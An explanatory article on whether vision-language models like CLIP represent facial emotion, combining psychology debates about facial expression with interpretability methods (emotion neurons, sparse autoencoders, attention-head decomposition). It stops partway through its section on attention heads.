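# Whether vision-language models represent facial emotion, and how to test it

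## What would it mean for a model to represent facial emotion?

Vision-language models are neural networks that learn from images and text together. Some score how well a sentence fits a picture, and others write text about a picture. Both kinds can connect a photograph of a smiling person with the word "happy". Researchers have found single neurons inside these models that respond strongly to smiling, grumpy or shocked faces. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes "emotion neurons" in OpenAI's CLIP model.

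If part of a model responds strongly to smiling faces, it may be responding to the emotion the picture presents, or to something that often appears with that emotion in pictures, such as bared teeth, a printed word or a birthday cake. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the model works and a decision about what "emotion" means, which psychologists disagree about.

### How CLIP works

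Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from public sources on the internet, searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. Nobody annotated these images for emotion, so anything CLIP learned about faces came from the accompanying text.

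The model has two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Both vectors live in a joint embedding space, where matching images and texts should lie close together. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the text vector u:

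sim(image, text) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

Training is contrastive. Each step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original work) and computes the similarity of every image with every text. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the N similarities of the true pairs and lower the N² − N similarities of the false ones. Anything that helps tell the right caption from the wrong ones lowers the training loss. If captions with the word "grieving" mostly accompany pictures of coffins and black coats, detecting coffins lowers the loss, just as detecting grieving faces would.

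After training, CLIP can sort images into categories for which it never had labelled examples, a procedure with the name zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category, for instance "a photo of an angry face" and "a photo of a happy face", and takes the sentence whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image. To get probabilities, one multiplies each similarity by a scale factor s and applies the softmax function:

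p(sentence k) = exp(s · sim(image, text k)) / Σⱼ exp(s · sim(image, text j))

CLIP learns s during training, up to a cap of 100. At the cap, a difference of 0.02 between two cosines makes one sentence about 7.4 times as probable as the other, so wording matters. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by 1.3% over the bare label, and that averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5%. The probabilities sum to one over the sentences the user supplies, so CLIP can give a sentence a high probability even when none of them fits the image.

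Some CLIP models use a ResNet, an older convolutional design, as their image encoder, and others use a vision transformer. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the vision transformer's steps in detail. The transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image and accumulates information as it passes through the network. A stack of layers then updates all these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head takes a weighted sum over the patches and the class token and adds the result to the running representation. The layer's second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), contains the neurons, which are units with a single activation value for a given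 input and position. A final linear step maps the class token into the joint embedding space.

Every block adds its output to what is already there, so the final image vector is a sum of contributions. Researchers can measure how much one head added to the similarity between an image and the text "a photo of an angry face", or remove that contribution and see what changes.

### An actor's smile at a funeral

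A still from a film might show an actor playing a widower at his wife's funeral. He is smiling at a guest who has taken his hand. Behind them are a coffin and a row of people in black.

The facial expression is the visible configuration of the face. Here the lip corners are up, the cheeks are a little raised, and the lips are closed. The depicted emotion is what viewers take the character in the image to be feeling. Most would presumably say grief, perhaps with some gratitude toward the guest. The felt emotion is what the actor himself feels. He may be tired, or pleased that the take is going well, but we can't tell from the still.

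Three people could correctly label this image "smile", "grief" and "relieved" if the first was describing the mouth, the second was describing the scene, and the third had asked the actor how they felt. A model that answers "happy" may have described the mouth, but it has missed the scene, and whether it is right about the actor's feelings is a matter of luck.

The three also diverge in ordinary life. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschool children were promised a present but unwrapped something disappointing, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses, while the adult who had given it to them smiled. The children smiled back and said thank you, with eyes down and shoulders slumped. Context can also change how people read an unchanged face. *Context Reconsidered* reproduces a tightly cropped photograph of a woman's face that seems to show one emotion. The full picture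 shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open, so cropping it changes the depicted emotion without changing the facial expression.

An experimenter with nothing but images can test a model against the first two targets. Felt emotion needs outside evidence about the person.

### What psychologists dispute

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examined what it calls the common view, that a person's emotional state can be inferred from a characteristic configuration of facial movements. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose their emotions from their faces.

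Both sides of the argument can describe a face in the same vocabulary. The Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen first published in 1978, breaks facial movement into numbered action units, each tied to a muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 12 pulls the lip corners up; action unit 4 lowers the brows. The system takes no position on whether a movement expresses anything. Trained coders can record the widower's smile as 6 + 12 without a word about happiness or grief. The theoretical claim enters when someone attaches an emotion to a combination, as in these proposed expressions, which Barrett and colleagues collect:

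| Emotion | Proposed action units | What is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | Brows lowered, upper lids raised, lids and lips tightened |
| Disgust | 10 | Upper lip raised |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5 (or 5, 20) | Brows and upper lids raised (or upper lids raised, lips stretched) |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15, 17 (or 1, 4, 11, 15) | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners down |
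| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Brows and upper lids raised, jaw dropped |

All the facial movements in one version of the fear expression also appear in surprise, so a component that responded to raised brows and wide eyes could be mistaken for a detector of either emotion.

Under Ekman's basic emotion theory, a small set of emotions, usually the six in the table, have facial expressions that evolved and are universally recognisable. The theory allows for variation around a prototype and explains larger departures by processes separate from the emotion itself, such as display rules, the social conventions about which feelings to show and when. Part of the early evidence came from the Fore of Papua New Guinea. Ekman had Fore participants show how their faces would look in short emotional stories, and American students then picked the intended emotion from six words. The students correctly identified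 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad, 51% of the angry, 46% of the disgusted, 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful. Chance is about 17%, so the result is strong for happiness but barely above chance for fear.

The critics' central point is that inferring happiness from a smile requires P(happy | smile), not just P(smile | happy), the probability that a happy person smiles. P(happy | smile) also depends on how often people smile for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that people smile in a third of their happy moments and a fifth of their other moments, and are happy half the time. A smile then raises the probability of happiness from 50% to 62.5%, which makes it some evidence of happiness but not enough for a reliable diagnosis.

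Measured rates are not much better than the invented ones. Barrett and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols (2018) that covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted facial configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with raised cheeks, which is supposedly the authentic smile. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was. Few studies report how often a configuration appears when the emotion is absent, so its specificity is mostly unknown. Recognition also varies more than textbooks suggest. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, read the wide-eyed gasping face, the proposed expression of fear, as a threat.

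Lisa Feldman Barrett, the review's first author, explains this variety with her theory of constructed emotion. In this theory, "anger" names a set of varied instances that share no core facial expression. People construct each instance to suit the situation, using emotion concepts they have learned. The review explicitly takes no position on Ekman, and one can accept its numbers without accepting constructed emotion.

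Defenders of basic emotion theory have also revised their view. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, argue that people express more than 20 emotions through patterns of behaviour that unfold over time and involve more than the face. If they are right, the poor results for six static facial configurations are evidence against the old list more than against emotional expression in general. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a large experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, gives them some support. Participants watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported at least 21 kinds of experience. Their facial movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, and the average reaction to a video predicted the average experience very well.

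That last result is an average, but the same experiment found high variability between individuals. Averaging over many faces cancels out individual differences, such as one person smiling from embarrassment and another not moving at all. A CLIP-style model gets a single photograph, so it can't average out these differences.

Appraisal theorists, who belong to neither camp, hold that elements of an expression reflect separate evaluations of an event, such as whether it is new or an obstacle. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension of this to perception, in which observers first infer the evaluations and then the emotion. If a model worked similarly, some of its parts might track an evaluation such as novelty and match no emotion word.

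These disagreements affect what counts as a correct label. For a basic emotion theorist, the widower's smile still belongs to the happiness family, and he is following a display rule by using it to mask his grief. "Happy" is then a defensible label for his expression, though wrong about what he feels, and a collection of posed prototypes is a sensible place to start testing a model. For a constructionist, the same smile may be part of an instance of grief. "Happy" then records what a certain group of viewers says about a cropped face, and the prototypes are closer to Western stereotypes. On either view, some emotions may have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, written from an evolutionary standpoint, gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples, so a "jealous" label can only come from context.

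*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors who posed in response to detailed scenarios. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with even moderately reliable and specific facial configurations, and viewers' ratings changed when they could read the scenario next to the photograph. So the emotion label depends on what the viewer was shown, even when a skilled actor is portraying the emotion deliberately.

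Researchers can study depicted emotion without settling this debate, because both sides accept that viewers attribute emotions to faces and that researchers can measure how far viewers agree. A study has to state who the viewers were, whether they saw the face or the whole scene, and how they answered. The answer format matters because people agree much more when they choose from a short list of emotion words than when they answer freely, and they will call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" if the experiment allows it. Zero-shot classification with CLIP is also a choice from a short list, so if CLIP gives "angry" a high score among six prompts, that may be partly because the list left out another word that fits the face.

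### Four senses of "represents"

Claims that a model "represents" an emotion range from modest to very strong. Four senses are worth keeping apart.

In the weakest sense, a model represents facial emotion if the emotion can be decoded from its activations. A researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those activations and finds that it predicts the emotion label on new images. This shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned a shortcut; on film stills, it could get many labels right by detecting coffins instead of reading faces. Radford and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a model may not use all the information a probe can read, though their datasets need not involve faces to show this. On most of them, CLIP's zero-shot answers were 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate than linear classifiers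 trained on CLIP's own image features. Some of that difference may come from poor prompts or oddly defined classes, but a trained probe can evidently extract much information that CLIP's ordinary image-text comparison doesn't use.

A stronger claim is that a particular component responds selectively to one emotion. The component could be a neuron, an attention head, or a feature, which is a direction in the activations that represents one property. Two criteria that psychologists apply to faces also work well for components. Reliability is how often the component responds when a sad face is present, and specificity is how rarely it responds otherwise. A gallery of the images that activate a neuron most strongly can make it look very selective, but the gallery omits the sad faces that did not activate it.

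A response may be selective for an emotion in one set of photographs only because of incidental features of that set. The third sense therefore requires invariance, meaning that the response persists across different people, from photographs to drawings, and across the different cues that convey the emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem in research on infants, who may seem to tell happy faces from angry ones when they are sorting by visible teeth.

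Finally, the model may use the component. The standard test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, often by replacing it with its average over many images, to see whether the answers change. Gandelsman and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land and water backgrounds that can mislead a classifier about the bird. Removing the attention heads associated with the misleading cue raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48% to 73%, which is good evidence that those heads had been affecting the answers. A null result is harder to interpret. When the same researchers averaged away the direct contributions of every MLP in one large CLIP-style model, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Their method measures what a block adds directly to the output but ignores what it passes to later layers, so a neuron inside an MLP could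 have a large effect on the answers that this test barely detects.

A model represents facial emotion in a full sense only if the same component, or the same group of components, has both invariance (it follows depicted emotion across every style) and use (it influences the output). A model might rely heavily on a tooth detector to judge happiness, so that ablating the detector would damage its answers even though nothing in the model followed happiness as such. A component might also follow depicted emotion across every style but have no influence on the output.

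### Everything is built from cues

A component that responds to visual cues may still represent emotion, because cues are all an image contains. Human viewers also infer the widower's grief from cues such as a mouth, eyes, a coffin and black coats. Evidence that a neuron responds to raised lip corners does not show that it fails to represent emotion, since raised lip corners are part of a smile. The informative experiments remove or reverse a cue and compare the component's response with how it should have responded.

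If the film still is cropped to the face, removing the coffin and mourners, the correct response depends on whether a component is meant to track facial expression or depicted emotion. A component that tracks facial expression should respond as it did before, because the face has not changed. A component that tracks depicted emotion should respond differently, because the coffin was legitimate evidence of the man's emotion, and without it viewers see a man smiling pleasantly. The same response to the crop can therefore be a success on one account and a failure on the other.

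The crop cannot distinguish a component that represents depicted grief from one that detects coffins, because both would respond less. Telling them apart requires an image that changes the cue but keeps the depicted emotion the same, such as the same widower with the same smile in a hospital corridor. A group of viewers would need to confirm that they still read grief in the new image. A coffin detector should not respond to it, while a component that tracks depicted grief should respond about as strongly as it did to the funeral image.

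## Which neurons and features respond to facial expressions?

Neural networks had neurons for facial expressions before CLIP existed. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015) trained a convolutional network on labelled expressions and identified the patterns that most excited its neurons. The patterns resembled action units, and the researchers confirmed the match using the action-unit labels in one of their datasets. Their network was trained only on faces, so it could hardly learn much else. CLIP learned from captions of every kind, and the emotion neurons that Goh and colleagues found in it respond to much more than faces.

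### Three ways to look at a neuron

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on RN50x4, a mid-sized model with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. Their simplest method was to run a large collection of images through the model and look at the ones that activated a neuron most. They also ran images of English words, in black text on a white background, through the model and noted which words activated the neuron. This works because CLIP's image encoder learned to recognize written words, which also means that writing on an object can make the model misidentify it.

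Feature visualisation produces a synthetic picture that strongly activates a neuron, without needing a collection of images. The experimenter starts from an arbitrary picture, computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. The method works less well for neurons that respond to several kinds of image, because the resulting picture either overlays them all or shows only one.

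The team therefore developed a version that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, or facet. For the face facet they took photographs from two face datasets and trained a linear probe on the network's lower layers to tell these from ordinary images. They then searched for the image x that maximises

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) stands for the lower-layer activations, f for the rest of the network up to the neuron, w for the probe's weights, and ⊙ for elementwise multiplication. The first term is the neuron's activation. In the second, g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the neuron, and w picks out the contributions typical of faces. A simpler second term, wᵀg(x), would reward any face in the picture, even one unrelated to the neuron. The team also tried this simpler term and got much worse pictures.

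With the face facet, the images generated for the emotion neurons show smiling, crying or wide-eyed faces. They are good evidence about which kind of face excites a neuron, but poor evidence that it responds mainly to faces, because the second term itself tends to produce a face.

In a sample of 50 neurons from the layer, the team judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%.

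### What the emotion neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues report dozens of emotion neurons. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". The surprise neuron responds to shocked faces, even when most of the face is hidden, and to "OMG!" and "WTF". As a group, the emotion neurons respond to body language, to the expressions of animals as well as people, and to drawings. The team also counted a "creative" neuron, which responds to art studios, partly because some psychologists' emotion wheels include the word.

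Some neurons respond to a narrower range of images. The "silly expression" neuron responds most to the duckface, a pout popular in selfies, and to peace signs. It seems to track a facial expression, or at least a pose. The happiness neuron also responds to the printed word "joy", so it can't be tracking facial expression alone.

A component that tracks depicted emotion would respond this broadly, but so would one that lumps together whatever tends to appear with happy captions. The team leaned towards the second description. They compared these neurons to topic features in language models, which activate for words that appear in similar contexts, and warned that the phrase "concept neuron" can lead to over-interpretation. They also noted that the emotion neurons "simply respond to cues associated with an emotion". The neurons may misclassify those cues, and even a correctly classified smile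 or word may not match what anyone in the picture feels.

The same layer has neurons for image style and for fictional worlds, both of which matter when the evidence includes drawings. Art-style neurons respond to how a picture was drawn, rendered or photographed. OpenAI's summary of the work also lists a neuron that responds to signs of digital alteration. Fictional-universe neurons respond to the characters and objects of one invented world. The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the costume, comic-book drawings, spiders and the written word "spider", as well as to other heroes and villains from the films and comics. By contrast, a person detector in an older image network, Inception v1, responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. A comic panel of a grinning Spider-Man villain would presumably activate a style neuron, the Spider-Man neuron and the happiness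 neuron together, so replacing it with a photograph of a grinning man changes several things at once.

### Below the strongest activations

The images that activate a neuron most strongly are, by definition, unusual. To see what weaker activations mean, Goh and colleagues divided a neuron's range, from its most negative to its most positive activation, into equal bands and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata, a co-author, labelled more than 1,500 images this way. He did know the hypothesis, since the team chose the categories with a guess about the neuron in mind.

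The one emotion-related neuron they studied in this way is the "mental illness" neuron. Its strongest activations come from images containing words: names of negative states such as "depression" and "lonely", words for treatment such as "therapy", and insults such as "psycho". Faces that look sad or stressed activate it more weakly, as do pictures of drugs. Sport, exercise and music events produce its most negative values. A gallery of its top images would therefore show mostly text and hide the response to faces. A neuron for East Africa showed a similar pattern. Flags and country names dominated its strong activations, while the far more common medium ones were mostly about people's ethnicity.

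Plots of this kind show precision, the share of a neuron's activating images that belong to the category, but not recall, the share of the category that activates the neuron. Suppose a collection holds a million photographs, 10,000 of them of sad faces, and a neuron activates strongly for 100 photographs, 95 of which show sad faces. Its precision is 95%, so the plot will look excellent, even though the neuron does not activate strongly for the other 9,905 sad faces. Those faces sit in the band around zero with nearly everything else in the collection, so a small sample from that band will contain almost none of them.

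Measuring recall requires collecting images of a category first and then recording the activations. The team did this for their Donald Trump neuron, using photographs of various public figures speaking at microphones. They published neither a test of this kind nor a blind-labelled plot for the happy, grumpy or shocked neurons. The evidence for those neurons consists of visualisations, top images and matching words, which is enough to show that they respond to the expressions but gives little indication of how often they fail to.

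### Emotion words as sums of neurons

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet the model can match pictures to the rarer words as well. Goh and colleagues asked which neurons this involves. They simplified the last steps of the model, ignoring where things are in the image, so that the score for an image and a text becomes

score ≈ xᵀWu / (‖x‖ ‖u‖)

where x lists the activations of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, u is the text vector, and W is a fixed matrix. For a given text, Wu is then a list of weights, one per neuron. A positive weight means that the neuron's activation raises the match with that text.

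Before applying the formula to emotions, the authors used it in reverse by fixing a neuron and searching for the text that matched it best. The search found strings about smiles for the happy neuron and strings about shock for the shocked neuron, including one that began with "omg!". However, the authors say they picked these from 28 candidates.

They then took a list of emotion words from a feeling wheel and put each into three templates, such as "i am feeling {emotion}", to get a weight list for every prompt. A sparse logistic regression, which is a classifier under pressure to use few inputs, selected the neurons that best told one word's weight lists from another's. Finally they removed by hand the neurons that responded to fragments of spelling. What remained was a short code for each word:

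| Emotion word | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

Jealousy may have no facial expression of its own, and CLIP's code for it combines a face-like ingredient with a circumstance, someone's success. Other codes include objects and places. The code for "powerful" includes a lightning neuron, "let down" includes one for destruction, and "persecuted" includes one that mainly responds to jails. "Embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012.

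Some of the neurons in these approximations are troubling. The one for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture, "confident" includes one for overweight people, and "accepted" includes one for LGBT symbols. If the approximation is right, signs of Asian culture in a photograph raise its match with "I feel pressured" regardless of the person's expression, so a cue unrelated to the depicted emotion affects the emotion score.

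The formula is an approximation, so the study checked it by giving the model a blank image, artificially raising the activation of the top neuron in each code, and confirming that the score for the corresponding emotion word went up. This shows that the top neuron in each code can push the score in the right direction. The test doesn't cover the other neurons in the code, or show how much any of them matter when the model sees a real face. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), a later study of the same family of models, uses a finer unit, a neuron paired with one of the attention heads through which it reaches the output.

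The weights in Wu depend on the text and on W, and no photograph enters the calculation. "Bored = relaxed + grumpy" means that images which activate both neurons will match the word "bored" better, but the codes don't show whether photographs of bored people actually activate both.

The study's most striking result may also largely reflect how people use emotion words in English, since every weight list came from a sentence. The result comes from applying non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each list as a sum of a few shared patterns. Two patterns roughly matched valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), the two axes that psychologists most often use for mood. Seven patterns came close to a familiar set of categories: happy, surprised, sad, bad, fearful and angry, with an affection-related group that included "loving" and "lonely" in place of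 disgusted.

There is some evidence for a valence axis derived from pictures. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), a preprint, averages the CLIP image embeddings of about 450 emotion-related pictures within nine emotion categories and takes the direction along which the nine averages differ most. Positions along this direction correlated at r = 0.636 with people's ratings of how pleasant 11,811 other images were, accounting for about 40% of the variation in the ratings. Random directions never exceeded r = 0.112. The images were of all sorts, so CLIP may get much of this valence from what is happening in a picture and little of it from faces.

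### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at neurons one by one misses anything the model represents across many of them. In an example unrelated to emotion, OpenAI found that CLIP often recognises that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The usual explanation for both problems is superposition. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) explains that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to share neurons.

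A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write the two steps as

z = σ(W_encᵀ(x − b)),  x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list z of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the features that are active. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some versions do this by penalizing the size of the entries in z; others keep only the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Training doesn't specify what each feature means, so researchers have to work it out afterwards, usually by looking at the images that activate the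 feature most. The precision and recall problem therefore applies here too.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on models such as CLIP. They found that the resulting units came much closer to having a single meaning than the models' own neurons, by a measure they checked against a large user study. But Klotz and colleagues list several ways a feature can still go wrong. One concept may split over several features, with one for smiling children and another for smiling politicians, for example. A general smile feature may not respond to some smiles because a more specialised feature responds instead. Things that usually occur together, such as a smile and a birthday cake, may merge into one feature.

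Images also seem harder than text to break into features. Joseph and colleagues report that good autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small use 12 to 74 active features per word fragment, while theirs for one CLIP model needed over 500 per image patch. When they allowed only 64 or 128 active features, some still had several meanings. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into the training of CLIP itself, which lets researchers name a feature by the words that activate it most. Its "British" feature responds to currency, buildings and food in images but mostly to city names in text, so these names need checking too.

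Klotz and colleagues devised a better check, using generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature that matches the label "striped belly" should switch on when the stripes appear and off when they disappear. Many features may match a label statistically only because of the background or something else that accompanies the attribute, and these should fail the test. The test could reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random weights, which several common measures of interpretability could not. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less well to the controlled changes. The experiments used birds and everyday objects, and an equivalent for faces would need pairs in which only the expression changes.

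### Sadness and pallbearers

The most direct attempt to find emotion features in a CLIP-style model with this method is *Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*, an informal post on Hytopoulos's personal website. It analyzes SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP, using an existing autoencoder trained on 210 million images from Reddit. The autoencoder expands SigLIP's image embedding of 1,152 numbers into 262,144 features and keeps the 128 strongest for each image.

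To connect the features with emotions, Hytopoulos used EMOTIC, a dataset of about 23,000 images of people with 26 emotion labels. After passing each image through SigLIP and the autoencoder, Hytopoulos averaged the feature activations over all images with the same label. Each average is an "emotion direction", and its largest entries are the features that count most towards the emotion. The analysis used the full pictures, which show people in their surroundings, without cropping them to the faces, so each label in effect applied to a whole scene.

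The descriptions of the five leading features for "sadness" and the five for "peace" don't include any facial expressions. The features for "sadness" were, in order, American pallbearers carrying veterans' caskets, the Ghanaian dancing pallbearers who became an internet meme, obituary photographs, African safari animals fighting, and pallbearers from other countries. Those for "peace" were people tanning their legs on a beach, people passed out on couches, black-and-white pictures of older people on benches, priests giving sermons, and bicycles.

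The feature descriptions come from the Reddit images that activate each feature most, while the ranking comes from average activations on EMOTIC, so the analysis doesn't quite show that SigLIP recognizes sadness from coffins. EMOTIC shows people in ordinary situations and presumably contains few coffins or fighting zebras. If these features are active on its sad images, something else in those images must be activating them, perhaps dark clothes, muted colors or solemn faces. Someone would have to look at the EMOTIC images that activate the pallbearer feature to find out.

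Another reason for caution is that the dictionary is 228 times as long as the embedding, which is a concern if large dictionaries respond less well to controlled changes. The author's accounts also differ. An earlier post, *Interpretable Emotional Intelligence*, reports 65,000 features and says that feature 61207, the leading one for "esteem", shows groups of men from television and film. In *Emotion Bias in Vision-Language Models*, a feature with the same number from the larger dictionary shows male world leaders. Feature numbers in separately trained dictionaries are unrelated, so one of the labels is probably a mistake. Both accounts associate esteem with men, and the author lists SigLIP, EMOTIC's annotators, Reddit and the sparsity constraint as possible sources of the bias.

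The analysis shows that searching for features with emotion labels on whole scenes can return ones that are not about faces. To find a feature for sad expressions, an experimenter has to control the scene when choosing the images.

### Expression features in generative models

No peer-reviewed study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the search for emotion neurons in a CLIP-style image encoder with faces and proper controls. Recent work has moved to generative models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model, and has mostly examined the language-model layers. A component in those layers may respond to a smile because the encoder has already detected one.

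In the peer-reviewed paper *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closest to the controlled pairs that the SigLIP analysis lacks. They used an image editor to make distinct emotional expressions neutral while keeping the rest of each image. For each of four emotions, they averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two versions over many pairs to get a direction. Tracing the neurons that contributed to each direction, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B, they found neurons for situational cues in the middle layers and neurons for the emotion itself in the deep layers. If that division is right, a coffin and the word "grief" would involve different neurons in the same model. But the edited pairs can't separate an expression from cues such as visible teeth, because whatever the editor changes to make a happy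 face neutral becomes part of the "happy" direction.

In the preprint *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched three generative models for neurons that respond to particular emotions, using photographs from AffectNet, a large collection of faces with emotion labels. They computed how often each neuron was active for angry, fearful, happy, neutral and sad faces, assigned it to the emotion with the highest rate, and scored it by the gap between that rate and the second highest. The 0.5% of neurons with the largest gaps became the set for each emotion. This rule always returns a set, however small the gaps are, so the selection alone is weak evidence that the neurons are specific to an emotion. The researchers therefore tested the sets on separate images and found that switching a set off impaired recognition of its own emotion far more than recognition of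 the others.

They selected neurons using only faces that the model had classified correctly. This reduces noise, but the face's label and the model's answer then always agree, so the selection can't distinguish neurons that track the expression from neurons that track the answer. The neurons selected for each emotion also overlapped more with those for the same emotion in recorded speech than with those for other emotions. The overlap was small, but it suggests that some of the selected neurons respond to the emotion category and are not specific to faces.

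The choice of photographs matters a great deal. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, also a preprint, extracted directions for Ekman's six emotions from three generative models, using several sets of images and stories. The main axis of variation among the six correlated fairly consistently with human ratings of valence, much as in CLIP's emotion words, but its correlation with arousal depended on the set of images or stories. Each correlation is based on only six points, one per emotion.

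They then compared how similar the six directions were to one another in each case. When two models received the same images or stories, these patterns of similarity correlated at a median of 0.95. When one model received material from two different sources, the median was 0.66. Much of the strongest disagreement came from RAF-DB, which, like AffectNet, consists of real faces. In the AffectNet directions, disgust was near anger and fear was near surprise, pairs that people also tend to confuse. In the RAF-DB directions, disgust was near happiness and fear was near anger in all three models. So a "disgust" direction from a single collection of faces may partly reflect how that collection's makers chose and labelled their photographs.

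## Are there attention heads for facial expressions?

Goh and colleagues found their emotion neurons in CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder. In the vision-transformer versions of CLIP, most of the direct contribution to the image vector comes from attention heads, and little comes from neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for specialised heads by giving each head a list of short text labels. A few of the labels mention facial expressions, but the strength of this evidence depends on how the method picks labels.

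### The image vector as a sum of heads and patches

Since each block of a vision transformer adds its output to what is already there, the image vector is a sum of separate terms. Let z⁰ be the class token at the start, aˡ what the heads of layer l add to it, mˡ what the MLP of layer l adds, and P the final matrix that maps the class token into the joint embedding space. Then

image vector = P z⁰ + Σₗ P aˡ + Σₗ P mˡ

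The attention terms split further. A head gives every position i in the image (each patch, and the class token itself) a weight αᵢ, and these weights sum to one. It multiplies the vector zᵢ at that position by a fixed matrix W, scales the result by αᵢ, and adds up the results. Since α and W differ from head to head and layer to layer,

P aˡ = Σₕ Σᵢ c(i, l, h),  where c(i, l, h) = αᵢ P W zᵢ

Each term c(i, l, h) is the vector that one patch contributes through one head. It lies in the joint embedding space, so a researcher can compare it with any sentence. Summing over the patches gives the head's total contribution to the image vector. The dot product of that total with the vector for "a smiling face" is how much the head adds to the image's match with those words, before cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths.

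The real model also normalises the class token just before applying P, a nonlinear step. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation for each image and build them into P, so the terms still sum to the model's output. The size of one head's contribution therefore depends partly on what the other components have added.

Summing over heads and layers gives each patch's contribution, which can be shown as a heat map. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, these heat maps correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. A similar map for one head and one sentence could show whether a "smiling" contribution comes from the mouth or from another part of the picture, such as a birthday cake. But by the late layers, each patch vector also contains information from other patches, so a contribution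 from the mouth patch may not be only about the mouth.

The team studied an open version of CLIP's ViT-L model, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. To find out which terms matter, they ablated groups of terms by replacing them with their averages, then measured the drop in zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. When they ablated the attention layers cumulatively from the first upwards, accuracy changed little until only the last four remained, then fell sharply when they ablated those too. Ablating the class token's attention to itself lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.38%. The team therefore concentrated on the last four layers (20 to 23), which hold 64 heads.

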